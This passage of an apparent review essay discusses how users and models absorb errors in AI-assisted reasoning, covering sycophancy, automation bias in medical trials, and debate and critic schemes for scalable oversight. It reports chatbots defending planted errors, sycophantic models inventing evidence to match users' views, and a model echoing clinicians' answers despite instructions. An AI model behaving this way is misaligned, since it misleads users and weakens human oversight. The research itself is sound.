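Checking steps five to ten can't reveal the error in step four, because those steps follow correctly from it. The student needs a check that could fail if the swap were invalid. They could calculate the original integral numerically and compare it with the final formula, or try a special case with a known answer.

In Şenol's second experiment, someone who judged the conversation by its consistency would have had little warning that the model was failing. GPT-4o-mini had to track budgets, warehouse stock and similar records over 100 turns and answer a question at each one. Its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Meanwhile, the similarity in wording between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, on a scale up to 1. A score for whether consecutive reasoning steps avoided contradicting each other fell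 only from 0.54 to 0.47.

The models in this experiment were fairly weak. Even the hardest questions were too easy for Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, so current systems would probably not collapse within 20 turns as these did. But when a stronger model does adopt a wrong total, correct additions to that total will look just as orderly as they did here.

### People who absorbed planted errors

So far the model has been the one to accept an error. The planted-misinformation study by Liu and colleagues instead tested whether people would accept errors from GPT-4. In the quiz, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a ranking that the researchers had scrambled and justified it with claims such as that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is scarce. The article summary contained 11 altered details, and the travel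 advice contained 20 false claims. The chatbot defended its errors when challenged.

In the quiz, people who absorbed little of the misinformation read the chatbot's response and then ranked the items themselves. One of them asked what conditions on the moon were like and how each item could help, and used the answers to make a ranking. People who absorbed more switched between the chatbot and the quiz three or four times in ten seconds, copying one position after another. In the travel task, they pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who absorbed little pasted one to three times a minute.

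Nine people in the quiz hesitated, questioned the chatbot and then gave in. Their questions were often good ones, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", since the lack of air is enough to rule out matches. But they put the objection to the chatbot that had made the error, even though they had a search engine available. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". Liu and colleagues describe this as noticing a possible problem without acting on it.

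The study can't show that these habits caused people to miss the errors. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and people who were short of time or knew little about the subject may have copied more and also noticed fewer errors. The chatbot was also instructed to stand by its errors, which made follow-up questions less useful than they might be with a model that sometimes backs down.

### What three endorsements are worth

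When the model endorses a step, a person should become more confident in it only to the extent that the model endorses true steps more often than false ones. Suppose the student gives the swap a 60% chance of being valid, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model endorses 90% of true steps and 80% of false ones. Each endorsement should then multiply the odds by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. If the student wrongly assumes that the model endorses only 20% of false steps, they will multiply them by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5.

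| Endorsements so far | Student's confidence, assuming 20% | Warranted confidence, at the real 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One | 87% | 63% |
| Two | 97% | 65% |
| Three | 99% | 68% |

The student's arithmetic is correct, but the student is almost certain of a step that has about a one in three chance of being false. At the real rates, the student would need 36 endorsements to justify 99% confidence.

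Even 68% is on the high side, because the calculation treats the three endorsements as independent. In a single chat, the second and third may repeat the first. If they always do, they add no evidence and the warranted confidence stays at 63%.

An objection from the same model would outweigh five independent endorsements. The model objects to 10% of true steps and 20% of false ones, so an objection halves the odds that the step is true and lowers the student's confidence from 60% to 43%.

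These rates are invented, but an 80% endorsement rate for false steps is plausible. When asked to prove false statements in the BrokenArXiv test, Gemini 3.1 Pro went along with 84% of them. GPT-5.5, the best model in that test, went along with 28%, still more than the student assumed. The theorem-judging model that Cheng and colleagues trained accepts about 21% of false statements and 48% of true ones. It would annoy the student with needless objections, but a single endorsement from it would justify raising the student's confidence from 60% to about 78%, more than three endorsements from the agreeable model would.

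### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

The model in that example endorses steps at fixed rates, whatever the student thinks of them. A sycophantic model's replies depend on what the user has just said, so the user can mistake their own opinion, repeated back to them, for independent evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this process mathematically. The simulated user updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, so any harm must have a cause other than careless thinking.

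The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user endorses one of the claims, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. In some fraction of rounds, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever evidence best supports the claim the user just endorsed, making it up if necessary. In the rest, it is impartial and reports one of the two pieces at random.

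A user who believes the chatbot is always impartial multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5 after each reply that supports it. To become 99% confident in the false claim, they need 12 more replies for it than against it. An impartial chatbot will hardly ever produce such a lead. With a sycophantic chatbot, a few early replies supporting the false claim make the user more likely to voice it, and the chatbot then gives more replies that support it. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the users became at least 99% sure of the false claim at some point. Even when it was sycophantic in only one round out of ten, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

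Two remedies reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The first was to stop the chatbot from making things up, but it could still mislead some users by mentioning only the true evidence that favored one side. The second was to tell users that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let them estimate how much. These users were misled far less often and could recognize a very sycophantic chatbot, but a moderately sycophantic one still misled more of them than an impartial one did. Combining the remedies left some risk, partly because a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than invented ones.

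The title slightly overstates the result. Ville's inequality, which limits how often a gambler can turn one coin into 20, also limits how often an informed user in this model can be misled. The user's chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim is at most one in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible. The high rates occur when the user is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its replies, as the student is in the three-endorsement example. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

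Real users don't always act on their suspicions as the simulated ones do. Chandra and colleagues mention Allan Brooks, who became convinced during long chatbot conversations that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Brooks came to suspect that the chatbot was sycophantic, but the spiral continued. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that in real chat logs of such spirals, 36.3% of the chatbots' messages summarised what the user had said, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user. Chatbots often did both at once, rephrasing and extending a user's idea and then praising it. These logs come from cases that went badly, so they don't show how common such messages are in ordinary use.

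### Who solved the problem

When a guided derivation succeeds, it can be hard to tell how much the model contributed, because the user's hints may contain the answer. If the user asks "Are you sure?" only when a yes-or-no answer is wrong, the question reveals the right answer, and a model that always switches its answer when asked will score perfectly. A question such as "Have you checked the condition for swapping the integrals?" reveals that there is an error and where it is.

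A user also adds information just by rejecting bad attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of its attempts. A user who can recognise a correct solution and asks for up to five independent attempts will see the model succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The user may remember that the model usually succeeds eventually, and then trust its first attempt on a problem where they can't recognise a correct solution.

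Feedback from other models can also make this difference. An article in Scientific American describes a system built around a ChatGPT model that could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The system got the best score of those compared, six or seven out of ten. That score reflects the work of the whole group of models, just as Schwartz's physics paper reflects the work of both Claude and the expert who corrected it. Conversely, models work alone on benchmarks such as BrokenArXiv, so their scores are weak evidence of what they could do with a good guide.

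Two tests can help separate the user's contribution from the model's. The user can ask the same follow-up question after both right and wrong answers, and count how many right answers the model abandons. Researchers can also give the hints from a transcript to a much weaker model. If that model also solves the problem, the hints probably supplied most of the solution.

### Corrections that rescue a derivation

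It may not matter to the user who deserves the credit as long as the result is right. There is good evidence that correct information at the right time can keep a model accurate. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the errors in a conversation with correct totals, the largest models stayed almost perfect for 100 turns. Schwartz's corrections to the physics calculation are an example from real research.

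Şenol measured a particularly large benefit. In half of the long record-keeping conversations, a program replaced the whole history with a short, correct summary of the current records before each question. After turn 20 of the easiest conversations, the three models answered 82% to 86% of questions correctly with the summary and 10% to 14% with the full history. This is close to a best case for human correction, because the program never made a mistake and stepped in at every turn. The summary also shortened the text and removed the model's old replies, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the correct records.

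Still, removing the old replies may well matter. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors, whereas the weaker models in *Contextual Drag* did badly even when the prompt labelled the wrong solution as wrong. Once the student finds the invalid swap, they should probably open a new chat, paste in the first three steps and a corrected fourth, and ask the model to continue from there. They lose steps five to ten, which depended on the swap, but would lose fewer steps if they noticed the error earlier.

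If the student's correction replaces the swap with another invalid step, the new chat will start from that step as an established fact, and the old version will no longer be there to contradict it. Before pasting in the correction, the student could ask about the new step in a separate chat, without saying that it is theirs or that they believe it.

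## Whether the person or the model commits to an answer first

If the student asks about the new step without giving an opinion, the model has no opinion to agree with. The model's answer can also influence the student's judgement. A student who has just read that the swap in step four is valid tends to start from that answer and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If the student writes down their own verdict before reading the model's, they can compare the two and recheck the work where they differ.

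Suppose a person would get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone, the model gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. If the person answers first, the two will disagree on 38 questions. These include 14 of the model's 20 errors, but also 24 questions on which the model is right and the person is wrong. Someone who always sticks to their own answer will score 70, ten points less than the model alone. Committing first therefore shows the person which questions to check, but they still have to work out which answer is right.

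### Physicians given wrong advice

Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

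Qazi and colleagues tested a language model in the same way in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their randomised trial, run in Pakistan in summer 2025, included 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

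| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Summaries of the trial often quote the 14-point difference beside the two average scores, which are 11.6 points apart. The 14-point figure is an adjusted estimate from a statistical model. Both figures probably understate the harm in the cases with errors, because the averages also include three cases in which the advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores on the other cases by about 23 points on average.

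The physicians chose whether to consult the advice, and the researchers did not vary whether physicians had to answer before seeing it. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice can do harm even after training, but not whether answering first would have prevented that harm. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

### Trials that varied the order

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared AI-first and clinician-first workflows with 70 US clinicians. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a diagnostic partner. In the AI-first workflow, clinicians pasted in a case, read the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote their own. In the clinician-first workflow, they answered using ordinary references, pasted in the case and their answers, and could revise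 those answers after reading the model's analysis. In both workflows, the model could also produce a table showing where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

| Workflow | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with ordinary references | 75% | – |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% | 631 seconds |
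| AI alone | 87% | – |

The first row gives the clinician-first group's scores before they saw the model's analysis. Both workflows scored significantly higher than this baseline. The three-point gap between the workflows was not significant, though the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference (p = 0.026).

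This result is weaker evidence against committing first than it looks, because the researchers had not planted any errors. The model alone scored 12 points higher than clinicians using ordinary references, so a clinician who anchored on its answer would usually benefit. The trial does not report how many of the model's errors each group caught. After the clinician-first group read the model's analysis, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

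The order also affected the model's answers. Everett and colleagues compared the clinician's and the model's answers in 29 cases from each workflow. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list of five in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, and in 3% when the model went first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently of the clinician's answers, but it did not always do so.

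A good clinician and a good model will often list the same diagnoses, so some overlap is harmless. But the gap between the workflows suggests that the model was partly repeating the clinician's diagnoses, as sycophantic models do. A second opinion that repeats the first adds less, which may explain why the clinician-first group did no better. The researchers had not planned this small analysis in advance. Clinicians could avoid the problem the same way as the student, by keeping their answers out of the chat until the model has replied. A few participants did paste in only the case, against their instructions.

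*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, used images to test whether it matters who answers first. It asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles and 153 primary care physicians to name a wider range of skin conditions. The AI was right about 80% of the time. Human-first participants answered alone, then again with the AI's suggestion. AI-first participants answered with the suggestion on screen, then again with it hidden.

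Final accuracy was practically the same whether people committed to an answer before or after seeing the AI's suggestion, for lay people and physicians alike. But Xu and colleagues report that seeing the suggestion first led to worse results when it was wrong. If overall accuracy was equal, the AI-first participants must have done better when the suggestion was right. This would be expected if committing first makes people less willing to accept the AI's answers in general, without making them better at telling which ones are wrong.

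The researchers also measured the share of participants who were fully deferential, meaning that they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Among lay people, the AI-first order raised this share by 8.4 percentage points on average, which was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group that saw explanations from a language model. That is a difference of about four people, since the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions.

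Full deference is also a crude measure, because a physician who doesn't know the answer can count as fully deferring without following the AI. When the physicians worked alone, their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases. At that rate, around three in four would be wrong on all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, even without seeing its suggestions. This low starting accuracy also weakens the study's finding that wrong suggestions hardly affected physicians, because their accuracy had little room to fall.

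Experience probably gives some protection, since medical students deferred more than physicians on the same task. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the study, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

### What people do when they disagree with the model

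Having the person commit first is useful only if people handle the resulting disagreements well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded how 46 physicians working in dermatology handled such disagreements. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw a language model's choice and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and gave a final answer.

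The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with the model. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Nobody reconsidered their answers without the model, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the question. How well the physicians handled disagreements with the model depended largely on whether they thought a citation supported its answer.

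| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to the model's right answer | Gave up a right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| None supports the model | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

When the physicians thought no citation supported the model's answer, they were four times as likely to switch to a right answer as to a wrong one. When they thought a citation did support it, they switched to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones, even though they had committed to their own answer minutes earlier. No passage can truly support a wrong answer, so they had misjudged the citations in all 23 of those cases.

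The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had persuaded them. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the earlier finding that sources help people reject wrong answers. In the conservation study, people only had to check whether a passage contained a stated fact. A textbook passage can describe the right disease or drug without showing which answer is correct, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

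People can also be too stubborn. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which the person never sees the AI's answer. If the person and the AI disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. The researchers used decisions that people had already made without AI to calculate how often this procedure would have been right. It beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

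| Who settles the disagreement | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 20% |
| A second person, who has not seen it | 71% | 53% |

The second person sided with the AI far more often than the first, whether it was right or wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.5 for the second person and 0.4 for the first, so they were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The procedure did better mainly because the AI was right 77% of the time, so siding with it more often raised overall accuracy. On the cases where the AI was wrong, the procedure was 12 points less accurate than giving people advice, which makes it a poor way to catch the AI's errors. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

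### Whether the bias is towards machines

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the term "automation bias" for the result of the Qazi trial. They think the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, not a special tendency to believe machines. A physician who got the same wrong recommendation from a colleague or a textbook might have done just as badly.

The trial's design leaves room for this objection, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. Even an unbiased physician would do better with three extra pieces of good advice than with three pieces of bad advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians without AI scored 75% on a similar scale, close to the 73.3% scored by the physicians who got the flawed recommendations. The comparison proves little, because the physicians and possibly the cases were different, but it shows why a group without advice matters.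 Part of the 11.6-point gap could be due to help that the physicians missed out on rather than harm from the errors.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment that did include a group working without AI. Participants classified images of cells by whether dark or light cells were more common, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations on images that were 60% dark. People working alone misclassified 4% of those images. With the AI's recommendation, the rate was 35%, or 32% if the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong. The advice clearly misled people who would have been right without it, and the warning made little difference while the advice was present. The experiment doesn't show that people were misled because the advice came from a machine, since nobody got the same recommendations from a person.

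To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to show the same content under different labels. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) did this with 505 lay people, who rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that people should stick to a tradition because it is a tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

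| Label | Average logic rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

People were more lenient when they thought a person had written the comments than when they thought AI had, which is the opposite of what a general bias towards machines would produce. The label hardly affected ratings of the sound comments, so the human label made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. They also spent about three minutes less on the whole task when the label named a human as the main author.

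The result partly supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since people can readily accept bad reasoning without believing that it came from a machine. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the source makes no difference. It also doesn't transfer easily to diagnosis, because the participants were judging other people's opinions and did not need the comments to answer a question of their own. Nahar and colleagues note that people often rate AI writing lower but may prefer AI's help with decisions, especially if they think it is more capable than they are. A physician with a difficult case may well think that of ChatGPT.

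In an X-ray experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, researchers gave radiologists and other physicians advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The label barely affected how highly they rated the advice, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that physicians either favoured or distrusted algorithms. Radiologists were slightly more confident in their final diagnosis when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale.

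On this evidence, the objection is probably right that the trial did not demonstrate a bias specific to machines. A stronger test would give one group of physicians a wrong recommendation labelled as ChatGPT's, a second group the same recommendation labelled as a colleague's, and a third group no recommendation. If the test showed that physicians trust machines too much, teaching them how language models fail should help. If any plausible recommendation had the same effect, it would make more sense to change when physicians see it and what they can check it against. The harm to a patient is the same in either case, but a model can give the same wrong recommendation to far more physicians than a colleague can.

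### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a procedure that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people reason for themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

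Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews them, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Another experiment gave people part of the AI's solution and had them finish it. These participants relied less on wrong answers than people who got no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked even better.

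Asking for the person's reasoning first also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinician-first workflow took 57 seconds longer per case than the AI-first workflow, a difference that could have been due to chance. Without the six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was statistically significant.

A bigger drawback may be that people who have committed to an answer reject good advice. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians did not adopt the model's right answer in 61 cases where their own was wrong, and they gave up a right answer in only 17 cases where the model was wrong. They missed more than three times as many right answers by rejecting the model's advice as they lost by following it, although nobody measured how they would have done if they had seen the model's answer first. Whether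 people should still commit first depends on how often the model is right and how much worse it is to introduce an error than to leave one uncorrected.

All of these experiments asked people to commit to a whole answer. If the student had to work out each of the ten steps before reading the model's version, they would do the entire derivation themselves. It would take less work to commit only where a mistake is likely and hard to see afterwards. For example, before reading step four, the student could look up the condition for swapping the integrals and write down whether the integrand meets it. If the model's verdict differs from theirs, they can use the condition to help decide which is right.

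## Giving the judge an opposing argument or a critic

The student has to suspect that step four might contain a mistake before they would think to judge it ahead of reading the model's verdict. A second model could point to the step instead. In a debate, two models, or two copies of one, argue for opposing answers before a judge who usually knows less than they do. Suppose one debater argues that the student's final formula is right and the other argues that it is wrong. The second debater has to persuade the student to win, and its best argument is probably that the swap is invalid. The student still has to check whether the integrand meets the condition, but no longer has to find the bad step among ten.

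In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI through debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that this works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater then gains nothing from a false claim, because the opponent will expose it. But if the refutation is too hard for the judge to follow, for example because it takes a page of mathematics, the debater with the wrong answer can win.

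In a consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. A consultant defending the student's formula has no reason to mention the condition for the swap, so the student has to think to ask about it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position, which makes consultancy the closer match to an ordinary chat.

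### The first experiments

Michael and colleagues tested debate on questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had the full text and could show the judge short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

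The judges' mistakes had different causes in the two set-ups. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater might have found. In consultancies, 52% of the mistakes came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would do more effectively. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference in accuracy disappeared.

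Debate's advantage over consultancy returned with a stronger model. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo and selected the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

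Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with an AI judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The second result follows from how consultancy accuracy is calculated:

accuracy = ½ [*w*(right) + 1 − *w*(wrong)]

Here *w*(right) is how often the consultant persuades the judge when defending the right answer, and *w*(wrong) is how often it does so when defending the wrong one. A consultant that always persuades the judge brings accuracy down to 50%. In a debate, the opponent becomes more persuasive too, and in these tests the side with the right answer gained more.

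The judges in both experiments lacked a text that the debaters had. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as judges and added tasks in maths, science and logic where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but on the new ones it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges who were given the article did better than judges who followed a debate about it. Much of the benefit in the story experiments therefore probably came from debaters supplying evidence the judges lacked, whereas the student already has all ten steps.

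### Which answers people changed

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on claims about unfamiliar science and technology, without a hidden text. One question was about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights and so constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded the idea wasn't viable. Participants picked a statement, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy that defended an assigned statement, and then picked again.

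Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028), and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. The debate group started ten points lower, partly because more of its members held a false belief about the general topic. It finished nine points higher, but that gap could be due to chance. Looking separately at answers that were wrong at first and those that were right allows for the different starting points.

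In a similar experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives rates calculated from the published results of both experiments.

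| Experiment | Set-up | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |

In both experiments, people corrected about as many of their mistakes after a consultancy as after a debate. Debate did better because people abandoned far fewer of their right answers. A consultant who defends the right answer is good at correcting mistakes, but one who defends a wrong answer talks many people out of the right one when nobody argues back.

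When Rahman and colleagues assigned a consultant to argue against a person's wrong answer, the person ended up right in 75% of sessions. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, that fell to 19%, compared with 45% in debates. This second situation corresponds to the student proposing the invalid swap and the model going along with it. An opponent seems to help most in that case, because the student would otherwise hear no objection.

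Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both belief groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 56.0% in the mainstream group and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. The paper's headline figure for the mainstream group is the 15.2-point gap between final scores after debate and consultancy, and about half of that gap comes from consultancy lowering accuracy. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Sceptics were harder to talk out of a right answer, perhaps because they were also warier of the consultant.

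Consultancy also raised people's confidence whether or not they were right. Among mainstream participants who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by about 20 points with a consultant and 10 with a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50% confidence. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% with a consultant, though accuracy did not change. Confidence rose less with a debate, from 58% to 68%.

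Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one claim helps people judge a related one. After reading a debate, 89 people answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic, and 58.4% were right. That was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, because this group scored within a point of the group asked about the debated claim itself. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, which is too wide to show whether any benefit carried over.

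Combining several people's judgements looked more promising. The researchers put the participants' answers into groups of three and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate in a chat room, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

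### Why AI judges gained less

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. The table shows six of them, judging without any instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
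| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. At least one weaker model did benefit, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Most of the models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so they had few mistakes to correct and the debaters could add little.

To create more mistakes, the researchers instructed the judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic, which lowered starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised it by ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, but hardly at all for the other three proprietary models. Conflicting instructions may be part of the reason. The judge was told to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

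Another possible reason is the gap in ability between judge and debater. Kenton and colleagues had found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5's arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to it. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap on its own.

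### Critics that find faults and critics that invent them

A critic reads an answer and reports any faults it finds, or agrees that there are none, whereas a debater has to oppose the other side even when that side is right. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues tested model-written critiques of summaries. Saunders had earlier worked on Ought's one-step-at-a-time experiment. OpenAI tested critiques of computer code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of these studies, the critiques helped people find flaws, but critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but they also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

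Elasky and colleagues then tested when a critic helps an AI judge. One model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution, and a copy of that model acted as critic. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers averaged the judge's score on right solutions with its score on wrong ones, so a judge that accepted every solution would do badly.

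The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, so it helped them tell right solutions from wrong ones rather than just making them more suspicious.

In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. The researchers read samples of correct verdicts and found that the judge gpt-oss-20B had itself worked through the solution in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. A student could make the same mistake by reading the critic's report instead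 of the derivation.

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the pairs where the critic helped, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw only the opening statements or the rebuttals too. A single independent critique may therefore be enough, at least for problems like these. With only five pairs, the explanation of when critics help is still a hypothesis.

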